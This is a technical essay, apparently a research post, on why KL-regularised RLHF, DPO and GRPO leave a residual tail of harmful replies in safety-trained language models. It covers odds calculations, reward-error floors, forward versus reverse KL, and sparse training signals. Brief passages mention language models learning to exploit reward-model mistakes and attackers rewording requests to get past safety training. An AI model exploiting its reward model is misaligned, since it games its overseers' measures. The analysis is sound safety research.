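A hard rule can reduce the probability of harmful replies to zero. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never curse. The target distribution multiplies the anchor's probability by 1 for permitted texts and by 0 for texts with curses, which is equivalent to a reward of minus infinity for cursing. Permitted texts keep their relative probabilities. In the running example, such a rule would give half the probability to the refusal template, half to the group of other refusals, and none to harmful replies. A developer could sample exactly from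 this target by discarding every forbidden reply and drawing again, but would need a judge that recognised every harmful reply.

Removing the penalty would also produce a target without harmful replies. Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the replies with the highest reward. If a single text scores highest, the model produces only that text, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also helps prevent this collapse.

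### The odds rule

Z is the same for every reply, so it cancels when one compares two of them. For any two replies, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum from their ratio under the anchor and the difference in their rewards. If all harmful replies have one reward and all refusals another, the rule also holds for the totals:

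harmful-to-refusal odds at the optimum = the anchor's odds × exp(−Δ/β)

The anchor's odds in the running example are 9, which gives these results:

| Δ/β | Harmful probability | Chance of a harmful reply in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 1.8 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 2.2 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.041% (about one in 2,450) | 4.0% |
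| 16 | 0.0001% (about one in a million) | 0.01% |

Refusals become the majority once Δ/β passes ln 9, about 2.2. Each tenfold cut in the odds of a harmful reply requires raising Δ/β by ln 10, about 2.3, so making harmful replies as rare as one in a million requires raising it by almost 14 more.

The top reply can become a refusal while most samples are still harmful. In the version of the example where 600 of the 900 harmful texts open with "Sure", that opening starts with probability 0.60, against 0.10 for the "I" that opens every refusal. "I" becomes more likely than "Sure" when Δ/β passes ln 6, about 1.79. Greedy decoding then produces a refusal, although 60 percent of samples are still harmful. In the version with thirty different harmful openings, greedy decoding produces a refusal from the first row onward.

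The rewards and β affect the optimum only through the ratio of the reward gap to β. Multiplying all rewards and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the rewards of all replies to a prompt also leaves the optimum unchanged. For example, rewards of 1 and 0 lead to the same optimum as rewards of 0 and −1.

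Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that the KL penalty is central to why safety training fails. They call it "exactly the problem", because a harmful reply that is possible under the anchor remains possible under the fine-tuned model, even at the optimum. This is correct but establishes very little, because every softmax model leaves every reply possible, with or without a KL penalty in training. Su and colleagues concede in a footnote that training can push the probability of such replies close to zero. Their definition of a successful attack also requires the harmful probability to reach a chosen threshold, so it is not enough for a harmful reply to be possible. If the threshold is one in a thousand and the reward gap is 1, the odds rule puts the harmful probability at the running example's optimum below the threshold for any β under 0.11. However, their theorem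 concerns attackers who can reword the request, and a low harmful probability on one wording does not guarantee a low one on another.

### Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum

Many developers replace reinforcement learning with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of replies in which annotators preferred one to the other. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method, start from the formula for π* and solve it for the reward:

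R(y) = β × ln(π*(y) / π_anchor(y)) + β × ln Z

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, in which the probability that an annotator prefers a refusal to a harmful reply is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so Z cancels. Training can then fit the annotators' choices by adjusting the model's probabilities relative to the anchor's. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it remains implicit through the reference model (the anchor).

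The odds rule therefore also applies to DPO, where the reward gap depends on how consistently annotators prefer refusals. If they choose the refusal in nine pairs out of ten, Δ is ln 9, about 2.2. With β = 1, the probability of a harmful reply in the running example would be 50 percent at the optimum. With β = 0.1, it would be about one in 387 million.

If annotators choose the refusal over the harmful reply every time, no finite reward gap between the two fits their choices best. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and in the limit the harmful reply has zero probability for any β. The guarantee that every reply remains possible requires finite rewards, and unanimous preference data don't keep the rewards finite. A real training run would still stop at some finite gap.

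### When some harmful replies score better than others

The table assumes one reward for all harmful replies. A real reward model gives different scores to a detailed plan for fraud, a vague one, and one that comes with a warning. The factor exp(−Δ/β) then differs between replies, and the odds rule needs its average, weighted by the anchor's probabilities:

harmful-to-refusal odds at the optimum = the anchor's odds × average of exp(−Δ/β) over the anchor's harmful replies

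The replies with the smallest gaps dominate this average. Suppose half of the harmful probability in the running example has a gap of 0.5 and the other half a gap of 1.5, with β = 0.1. The average gap is still 1, but the harmful probability at the optimum is 2.9 percent, about seventy times the 0.041 percent that a uniform gap of 1 would leave. Almost all of it lies on the replies with the smaller gap.

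The average reward gap is therefore not enough to predict the total probability of harmful replies, and any variation around the average makes that probability higher than the table suggests. As β gets smaller, the prediction depends on fewer and fewer harmful replies, those the reward model scores closest to refusals.

### Weak penalties should leave almost nothing

The penalty explains a substantial harmful tail only when β is fairly large compared with the reward gap. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the ratio of two replies' probabilities by a factor of more than 10⁴³. With a gap of 1, the harmful probability in the running example would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁴, too small to detect with any feasible number of samples.

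The same calculation can be used to infer the reward gap from the rate of harmful replies. If a model trained with β = 0.001 had reached its optimum and still replied harmfully in 1 percent of samples, the reward gap would have to be about 0.007. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model would be scoring harmful replies almost the same as refusals. A uniform reward gap of ordinary size therefore cannot explain harmful replies sampled after training with a weak KL penalty.

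Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can fail. The target distribution may be wrong, or the model may approximate a good target poorly. Ending training too early can cause the second failure, and this is likely because the push against harmful replies weakens as they become rare.

Early stopping can even replace the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has reached a chosen KL divergence from the anchor. It adds that the objective of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, already limits the divergence at each step. In the running example, a run that stops at a divergence of 1.96 nats has a harmful probability of 5.7 percent whatever its β, provided that the proportions among the refusals and among the harmful replies have not changed. This is the same probability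 as at the optimum for β = 0.2. Complete refusal would add only 0.34 nats, so a modest limit on the divergence can leave a considerable probability of harmful replies even if the nominal penalty is tiny.

### Harmful replies that score as well as refusals

The target can also be wrong, because a reward model may give some harmful replies the same reward as acceptable ones. If two replies have the same reward, the factor exp(−Δ/β) is 1, so their ratio at the optimum is the same as under the anchor, whatever the value of β. If every refusal has a reward of 1, the template in the running example still has half of the refusal probability. A harmful reply that is wrongly given a reward of 1 also keeps its old probability relative to the refusals.

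Suppose that the reward model gives refusals a reward of 1, misjudges 1 percent of the harmful probability and rewards it equally, and gives the other harmful replies 0. In the running example, the misjudged part consists of nine texts with a total anchor probability of 0.009. As β shrinks, the correctly judged harmful replies disappear. The refusals, with an anchor probability of 0.10, share the whole distribution with the nine texts, and the harmful probability approaches

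0.009 / (0.10 + 0.009) = 8.3 percent

This is a *reward-error floor*. The misjudged 1 percent becomes 8.3 percent because the anchor complied nine times as often as it refused, so even a small part of its harmful probability is sizeable compared with its refusals. You can't see the problem from the top reply, because each of the nine texts has a probability of 0.9 percent, while the refusal template has 46 percent. Even if all nine open with "Sure", greedy decoding will still choose "I", which has a probability of 92 percent.

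The table compares three reward models. In all three, refusals earn 1 and correctly judged harmful replies earn 0.

| β | No errors | 1% of harmful probability earns 1 | 1% of harmful probability earns 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 13% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.041% | 8.3% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.000002% | 8.3% | 40% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 8.3% | 99.95% |

Weakening the penalty removes harmful replies if the reward model is correct, but it stops helping after a certain point if the reward model scores some harmful replies the same as refusals. If it scores those replies even slightly higher than refusals, a weaker penalty eventually makes the fine-tuned model worse, and below a β of about 0.04 the fine-tuned model mostly replies harmfully.

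*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives a general condition for this reversal. Two replies are equally likely at the optimum when the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the anchor. In a small simulation with 100 possible outputs, an output that was likely under the anchor had a reward of 0.75 and a less likely one had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the preference would switch at β = 0.132, and it did so between the tested values of 0.15 and 0.10. A weak penalty lets the optimum favour high-reward replies that are unlikely under the anchor, which is desirable only if the rewards are right.

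A reward error creates a floor only if it is concentrated on particular replies. Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose the reward is calculated the same way from a harm classifier that gives refusals a 100 percent chance of being acceptable and every harmful reply a 1 percent chance. With β = 1, the optimum again has a harmful probability of 8.3 percent. With β = 0.5, this falls to 0.09 percent, because the classifier still ranks every harmful reply below every refusal. Lowering β can therefore offset a small error spread across all harmful replies, but not an error that gives a few of them the same reward as a refusal.

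The floor describes the optimum, and a real training run can end above or below it. Another experiment in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum preserves the starting ratio between them, but all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. If safety training behaves similarly, a small group of misjudged harmful replies might disappear because refusals were more common at first, or might replace the refusals if the harmful replies were more common.

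The 1 percent above is only an assumption, and how often reward models make such errors has to be measured. Korbak and colleagues point out that reward models are imperfect proxies for what people want and that language models can learn to exploit their mistakes. They also cite studies in which two annotators agreed on the better reply in only 68 and 72 percent of comparisons. Those studies covered general tasks with many close calls, so the figures probably overstate the disagreement between a refusal and an openly harmful reply. But even very rare errors would be enough to leave harmful replies possible. For the floor in the running example to be as low as one in a million, the reward model could misjudge at most about one nine-millionth of the anchor's harmful probability.

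## Is reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty mode-seeking?

Reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty is mode-seeking in how it moves towards its optimum, but the optimum can have several modes. The term "mode-seeking" describes the behaviour of models that cannot match their target. Here the target is π*, the reweighted anchor, which a flexible model can match and which gives some probability to every reply that the anchor does. The direction of the KL divergence still matters before training has finished and when the model cannot tell some prompts apart.

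### Which distribution is the target?

The penalty KL(model ‖ anchor) is a reverse KL whose target is the anchor. On its own, it would pull the model back to the anchor, which in the running example replies harmfully 90 percent of the time. A mode-seeking model with that target would settle on harmful replies, the anchor's largest family. Adding the reward changes the target to π*, because J falls short of its maximum by exactly β × KL(model ‖ π*), as the derivation of π* showed. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that the gradient of J is −β times the gradient of KL(model ‖ π*), so each exact gradient step on J is also a step towards π*.

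With β = 0.2, for example, a model that always refuses has J = 0.539, while the maximum is 0.551. The shortfall of 0.012 is β times the reverse KL from this model to π*, which is 0.059 nats. Its reverse KL to the anchor is much larger, at 2.30 nats.

SFT on refusals and reinforcement learning differ in both their target and their direction of KL divergence, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of direction. Isolating it requires a method that minimises forward KL to π*. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the developer samples replies from the anchor, weights each by exp(R/β), and runs SFT on the weighted replies. The comparisons below assume this kind of SFT, with π* as the target in both directions.

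### Zero-forcing needs a zero

Minimizing reverse KL forces a reply's probability to zero only if the target distribution gives that reply zero probability. The target here, the optimal policy π*, gives positive probability to every reply that the anchor model does, so the objective doesn't force the probability of any of those replies to zero, including the harmful ones.

With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, π* replies harmfully with a probability of 0.041 percent. A model that always replied harmfully, with its harmful replies in the anchor's proportions, would have a reverse KL of 7.80 nats from π*, which would put J 0.78 below its maximum. A model that always refused would have a reverse KL of 0.0004 nats, which would put J 0.00004 below its maximum. Complete refusal is therefore almost as good as the optimum, although the optimum keeps some harmful probability.

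The same formula for π* has led to two seemingly contradictory conclusions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the anchor does. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that KL-regularised reinforcement learning is designed to collapse. The conclusions differ because they rest on different meanings of "collapse". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the word for a distribution that rules some actions out, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. A reply with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is not ruled out, but in practice nobody will ever sample it.

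### What decides how concentrated the optimum is?

GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether the textbook contrast between forward and reverse KL holds when the model can match its target. When they fitted a single Gaussian to a two-peaked target, they got the usual contrast. They then replaced the Gaussian with a categorical distribution, which has a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, and both directions of KL reproduced both peaks.

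A language model is closer to the categorical distribution than to the Gaussian, because a softmax can approximate any set of probabilities for the next token. If the model can match π*, its final distribution is π* whether the KL divergence is forward or reverse. The rewards, β and the anchor's probabilities then determine how concentrated that distribution is, through the odds rule. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, for outputs equally likely under the anchor, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 gives odds of 2.6 × 10⁴³ to 1. The optimum then has practically one mode because the reward difference is large relative to β, not because of the KL direction.

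In simulations, a model chose among 100 possible outputs. It started with equal probabilities and trained for 3,000 steps on samples from its own distribution. When the reference model also gave every output equal probability, a weak reverse-KL penalty led the trained model to put almost all its probability on the output with the highest reward. A strong penalty kept probability on more of the high-reward outputs, but it also left more on low-reward ones. In safety training, a penalty strong enough to keep refusals varied would similarly leave more probability on harmful replies.

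In another simulation, two outputs had equal rewards, but one was 15 times as likely as the other under the anchor. Training left this ratio roughly unchanged, as the equal-reward result predicts. In the simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1, the researchers tried both a reverse-KL and a forward-KL penalty. Each gave two peaks at some values of β and one at others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the optimum under a forward-KL penalty also concentrates on the best strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

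On this account, the reward causes the concentration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same view, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing a pressure that comes from maximising expected reward. Weakening a reverse-KL penalty therefore makes the optimum more concentrated, although the label "mode-seeking" might suggest that the penalty causes the concentration.

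If the target is responsible for the loss of variety, changing it should restore variety even with the same divergence direction. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by raising the rewards of good outputs that were unlikely under the anchor, so that all good outputs became equally likely at the optimum. When the task was to generate either 1 or 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer open-ended questions. With the changed rewards, the model gave an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of answer under a reverse-KL penalty and 4.62 under a forward-KL penalty, compared with 3.88 for a standard algorithm. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the gain with reverse KL is within the noise. A measure of how much answers differed in meaning hardly changed. The test supports the role of the target clearly in the number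 task but only weakly in open-ended answers.

Nearly all the ordinary runs in the number task collapsed to a single answer even though their optimum contains both answers, so the target does not fully explain what happened during training.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that reverse KL itself causes the collapse. They studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt, and argue that mode-seeking makes it reinforce the first high-reward solution it finds. This claim is about what happens during training, so it can be true even if the optimum contains many solutions.

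*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL penalty for mathematical reasoning in a small Qwen model, and suggests that the forward-KL penalty kept the outputs too varied. But changing the direction of the penalty also changes the target distribution, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* emphasises. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from mode-seeking.

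### When the model cannot tell prompts apart

A model that can match π* for each prompt separately may still be unable to match it for all prompts at once, because the same parameters determine its replies to every prompt. In that case, the direction of the divergence affects the optimum as well as the path towards it.

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the prompts in a group, 80 percent of which are harmful and 20 percent harmless, so it must use the same probabilities for all of them. The target is to comply with harmful prompts 0.041 percent of the time and to refuse harmless ones 0.041 percent of the time. Minimising the average forward KL averages the target probabilities, as SFT on mixed data does, so the model complies 20 percent of the time. Minimising the average reverse KL averages the log-odds instead. The target log-odds of refusal are 7.8 for harmful prompts and −7.8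 for harmless ones, so their weighted average is 4.7 and the model complies only 0.9 percent of the time.

| Share of harmful prompts in the group | Compliance with forward KL | Compliance with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 99.1% |

This is the textbook mode-seeking effect, except that reverse KL favors one kind of prompt rather than one peak of a distribution. When the model confuses harmful prompts with harmless ones, reverse KL leads it to nearly match the target for whichever kind is more common and neglect the other target. If most of the confusable prompts are harmful, harmful replies become much rarer, but the model would also refuse almost all the harmless prompts in the group. If most are harmless, harmful replies become more common.

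The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell at all which prompts are harmful, while a real model will usually have some information about this. It still gives a case where "mode-seeking" correctly describes the final behaviour of a safety-trained model.

### Reverse KL can move probability faster

Tajwar and colleagues defend a version of the "mode-seeking" label that applies even when the model can represent the target distribution. They accept that minimising either forward or reverse KL should then reach the target eventually, but show that the two can take different paths. Developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting, so a model's behaviour may depend on how far along its path it was when training stopped.

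Their analysis uses a categorical distribution with an independent score for each outcome. If a reply has probability p under the model and q under the target, one gradient step changes the logarithm of its probability by the following amounts, apart from a constant that keeps the total at one:

forward KL: η × (q − p)

reverse KL: η × p × [ln(q/p) + KL(model ‖ target)]

Here η is the learning rate. The forward-KL step depends on the difference between the model's and the target's probabilities for a reply. The reverse-KL step depends on the logarithm of their ratio, multiplied by the model's probability. It can therefore be large for a reply that is common under the model and much rarer under the target, but it is small for any reply the model rarely produces.

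Suppose a model gives refusal A with probability 8 percent, refusal B, which is worded differently, with probability 2 percent, and harmful replies the other 90 percent of the time. B has a slightly higher reward, so the target π* gives each refusal just under half. A forward-KL step raises the score of A by 0.42η and that of B by 0.48η, which begins to narrow the gap. A reverse-KL step raises A by 0.68η and B by only 0.20η, so A's lead grows at first even though the target treats the two equally. B catches up if training continues for long enough.

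Tajwar and colleagues prove that such differences between reverse and forward KL arise under certain conditions. When two outcomes are equally likely under the model but not under the target, reverse KL can separate them faster. When two outcomes are equally likely under the target and both should become much more likely under the model, reverse KL can favour the one the model already produces more often. If both should instead become much less likely, reverse KL can reduce the more likely one disproportionately.

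Tajwar and colleagues also illustrate the idea with a small experiment on a categorical distribution that can represent its target exactly. They explain that reverse KL quickly moves probability onto only some of the categories the target favours, whereas forward KL tries to cover them all. The experiment shows the first steps of training, so it does not contradict the simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, in which both directions of KL eventually reproduced the target.

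We can also use the update rules to roughly estimate how much faster reverse KL can be in the running example. The table uses a model with one adjustable score, as in the earlier SFT calculation, and a target that gives harmful replies a probability of 0.041 percent. Both columns assume plain gradient descent with exact gradients, very small steps and the same learning rate.

| Harmful probability reached | Time from 90%, forward KL | Time from 90%, reverse KL |
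|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 108 | 28 |
| 0.1% | about 1,290 | about 650 |

Reverse KL reaches 1 percent in about a quarter of the time, but its lead then shrinks. The two gradients become almost equal close to the target, so reverse KL is not much faster at removing the last part of the harmful tail.

This advantage depends on the starting point and the scale of the updates. If the model initially refused only once in a thousand tries and had the same target, the first reverse-KL step would be about 70 times smaller than the first forward-KL step. Reverse KL moves probability quickly between replies the model already produces, but is slow to make rare ones more likely. The gradient of J also contains an extra factor of β, so with β = 0.1 and an unchanged learning rate, reinforcement learning would take about 280 units of time to reach 1 percent, longer than forward KL. An optimiser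 such as Adam largely removes this factor by rescaling the gradients.

### What the larger experiments compare

Tajwar and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks, but these change several things at once. In one task, a transformer with 0.9 million parameters generated ten-token sequences, and the highest rewards went to tokens that were unlikely under the anchor. PPO, which samples from the current model, reached an average reward of 0.92. An on-policy version of reward-weighted SFT reached 0.88. A contrastive method similar to DPO reached 0.82 on fixed data and 0.92 on data from the current model.

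In another task, they rewarded language models for giving the shortest possible replies. The average length was 1 token for DPO on fixed data, about 20 for PPO and about 65 for on-policy weighted SFT, although the PPO and SFT figures were very uncertain. The researchers classify both PPO and on-policy weighted SFT as minimising a reverse KL, so something else must explain the difference between them. It may be that PPO directly lowers the probability of poor replies, which the researchers call a *negative gradient*, while weighted SFT only raises the probability of good ones.

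The negative gradient did not always make the preferred replies more likely. When a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained with DPO on general instructions, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected replies fell, and replies outside the data became more likely. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on different data, the preferred replies became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If safety training followed the Pythia pattern, the probability taken from a harmful reply would not necessarily go to a refusal.

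These experiments are good evidence that on-policy sampling and negative gradients can help training, especially when the best replies are rare at the start. They are weaker evidence about the direction of KL divergence, because none of them varied it alone. They measured reward and reply length, so they provide no direct evidence about rare harmful replies.

### Too much and too little harmful probability

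The two directions also differ in how they value the same error, even when they have the same target. In the running example with β = 0.1, π* has a harmful probability of 0.041 percent. If the model still has 1 percent, then

reverse KL = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.99959) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.00041) = 0.0224 nats

forward KL = 0.99959 × ln(0.99959/0.99) + 0.00041 × ln(0.00041/0.01) = 0.0083 nats

The reverse KL is 2.7 times as large because it weights harmful replies by their probability under the model, 1 percent, while the forward KL weights them by their much smaller probability under the target. The forward KL becomes the larger of the two once the model gives harmful replies less probability than the target does.

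| Model's harmful probability | Reverse KL(model ‖ π*) | Forward KL(π* ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.456 | 0.103 |
| 1% | 0.0224 | 0.0083 |
| 0.1% | 0.00030 | 0.00023 |
| 0.041% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001% | 0.00036 | 0.0011 |
| 0 | 0.00041 | infinite |

Reverse KL penalises an excess of harmful probability more heavily than forward KL, and a shortage less heavily. Their gradients differ in the same way. At a harmful probability of 0.001 percent, the gradient pushing the model back up towards the target is about eleven times as large under forward KL as under reverse KL. A reinforcement learning run that overshoots into almost complete refusal may therefore stay there for a long time, even though the optimal policy would give more harmful replies.

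The absolute values are small in both directions. At β = 0.1, reducing the harmful probability from 1 percent to the optimum would raise J by only 0.0022. A typical reward gap of 1 between individual replies is hundreds of times larger, so a developer could easily miss the improvement in a noisy reward curve.

### What do the labels predict correctly?

For refusals, reinforcement learning is mode-seeking in the sense that it can make an already common wording dominate early in training. At the optimum, however, equally rewarded refusals keep the relative proportions they had under the anchor, so the term gives no reason to expect a single wording there. SFT is mass-covering in that it trains the model to reproduce every wording in its data, but if the data contain only one template, the model learns to produce only that template.

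The label "mode-seeking" is accurate for the harmful tail in that reverse KL penalizes excess harmful probability relatively heavily and falling below the target only lightly. This does not imply that the tail disappears, because π* includes harmful replies. "Mass-covering" is also accurate, since forward KL will preserve harmful replies if they are in the target, whether that target is a contaminated dataset or π* itself.

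## Why does training push less on harmful replies as they become rare?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies, so once harmful replies are rare, training seldom samples one to penalise. Progress can therefore slow almost to a stop while harmful replies are still more likely than they would be at the optimum of the training objective.

### Training penalises only the replies it draws

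Most reinforcement learning algorithms for language models are *policy-gradient* methods. The developer samples a reply y from the model, subtracts a baseline b from its reward, and moves the parameters in the direction

(R(y) − b) × gradient of ln P(y)

The baseline is usually an estimate of the average reward for that prompt, so replies that score above average become more probable and the others less probable. These updates, averaged over everything the model might produce, equal the gradient of the expected reward. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a single update directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only if the model produced it. Otherwise, the reply loses probability only indirectly, because other replies gain it or because training penalised a similar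 reply.

Even with exact gradients, which need no sampling, the push weakens. Take the one-parameter model used earlier for SFT, where s is the score of refusing minus the score of complying. Without a KL penalty, the expected reward is Δ × (1 − ε) plus a constant, and its slope with respect to s is Δ × ε(1 − ε). The softmax adds a second factor of ε(1 − ε), as before, so

dε/dt = −Δ × ε²(1 − ε)²

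When ε is small, it again falls roughly as 1/t, as in SFT on refusals. With a reward gap of Δ = 1, ε takes about 121 units of time to fall from 90 percent to 1 percent, and about 1,026 to reach 0.1 percent from the same start. A larger reward gap shortens both times by the same factor but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

Sampling also makes this weak push irregular. Suppose the harmful probability is 0.1 percent, the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful reply, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.999. A sampled refusal has a reward only 0.001 above the baseline and raises s by one millionth, while a sampled harmful reply has a reward 0.999 below it and raises s by almost 1. Harmful replies therefore supply 99.9 percent of the average push, although they make up only one in a thousand samples.

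The baseline causes this imbalance. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong replies contribute nothing to the update. In safety training, every sampled refusal would then raise s by 0.001, so harmful replies would lose probability even if the model never produced one. But each update would also raise the probability of whichever wording of the refusal the model had just produced. If that wording had half the probability, its score would rise by 0.5, 500 times the rise in s. Developers use baselines to reduce this noise.

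### Eight samples per prompt

Many algorithms draw a group of replies to each prompt and compare them with each other. If each of G replies is independently harmful with probability ε, the chance that a group contains both refusals and harmful replies is

1 − εᴳ − (1 − ε)ᴳ

The table gives the results for groups of eight.

| Harmful probability | Both kinds | All harmful | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
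| 90% | 57% | 43% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 57% | practically 0 | 43% |
| 1% | 7.7% | practically 0 | 92.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | practically 0 | 99.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | practically 0 | 99.92% |

When the probability of a harmful reply is 0.1 percent, only about one group in 125 contains one. Each group would need almost 700 replies for half of the groups to contain a harmful one.

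Each reply's baseline is often the average reward of the other replies in its group (the leave-one-out baseline). A group of eight refusals then produces no update, because all eight get the same reward. A group with one harmful reply raises s by 0.125. The average over many groups is still the exact gradient, 0.001, but most groups contribute zero and a rare one contributes a large step.

The optimiser Adam helps less here than in SFT, because it can't enlarge a gradient that is exactly zero. With common settings, Adam averages past gradient sizes over roughly a thousand steps. If harmful replies turn up less than once in that many steps, each one moves s by about the same amount in the one-parameter model, so the harmful probability again falls roughly as 1/t.

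### When every reply in a group has the same score

GRPO, the group-based algorithm mentioned earlier, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with seven refusals and one harmful reply, the harmful reply gets −2.65 and each refusal gets +0.38. The division makes the update about 2.6 times as large as under the leave-one-out baseline, but it doesn't make such groups more common.

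*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all replies in a group receive the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the reward part of GRPO's gradient, leaving only the KL penalty, if there is one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on prompts where the model succeeds only sometimes. This is mostly an advantage for mathematics problems, since a problem the model almost always solves needs little more training, but a request the model refuses 999 times in a thousand may still need more.

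The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the anchor in every group, including those where the reward has no effect. In the one-parameter model with the running example's anchor, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal harmful probability is 0.041 percent. When the model is at 0.1 percent, the penalty lowers s by 0.0009 per group, or 0.114 over the 125 groups it takes on average to draw one harmful reply. Under the leave-one-out baseline, that reply then raises s by 0.125, so about nine-tenths of the increase only offsets the penalty. If several hundred groups pass without a harmful reply, the harmful probability rises in the meantime.

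*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists existing general remedies for equal-score groups: resampling them, predicting and skipping them, or constructing a training signal from the uncertainty of the model's token choices. Skipping all-refusal groups saves computation but doesn't make harmful replies less likely. Resampling can find harmful replies, but when their probability is 0.1 percent, it takes about a thousand replies per prompt to find one.

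### GRPO in safety training

Studies of GRPO in safety training have mainly examined groups in which every reply is harmful. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models on harmful prompts, with a reward of 1 for safe replies and 0 for unsafe ones. In half of the groups of eight, every reply was unsafe, so the group gave no reward signal. On difficult prompts, the share of unsafe replies stayed high throughout training, while their meanings became more varied.

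Chen and colleagues attribute the growing variety to the two terms that remain in their version of GRPO when the reward signal vanishes. These are a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. If all the replies within reach are unsafe and score the same, the optimal distribution is each reply's probability under the anchor, raised to a power below 1 and rescaled so that the total is 1. Their experiments weight the two terms equally, which makes the power one half, so a reply that was 100 times as likely as another under the anchor becomes only 10 times as likely. Without the entropy bonus, the optimum would be the anchor itself.

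The formula for mixed groups gives the same result at both extremes, but Chen and colleagues worry mainly about prompts that the model almost never refuses. When nearly all replies are safe, they take the missing signal to mean that training on that prompt is saturated. This is reasonable if the goal is a low average rate of harm, but it is too optimistic for the harmful tail, because groups of eight look almost the same whether the probability of a harmful reply is one in a thousand or one in a million.

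Their remedy, Beacon, adds SFT on a safe reference reply to every harmful prompt. This term raises the probability of a refusal at every step, whether or not the model has sampled one. Beacon also pairs the best and worst replies in each group and discards the quarter of pairs that differ least. For harmless prompts only, it scores replies for usefulness as well as safety and adds an extra KL penalty. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are sets of harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

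| Training | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
| SFT and GRPO | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Three general methods for handling equal-score groups did no better than plain GRPO on the average of these and one further safety benchmark. Removing the reference replies from Beacon raised the average error from 1.9 to 4.7 percent, and removing the filter on pairs raised it to 5.4 percent. Other rows of this comparison are less reliable. One reports an average error of 2.4 percent and a refusal rate of 14.4 percent on XSTest, which is impossible if XSTest makes up a quarter of the average, as it does in the main results. The safety tests used one reply per prompt, so they show that Beacon reduced common failures but provide little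 evidence about rare ones.

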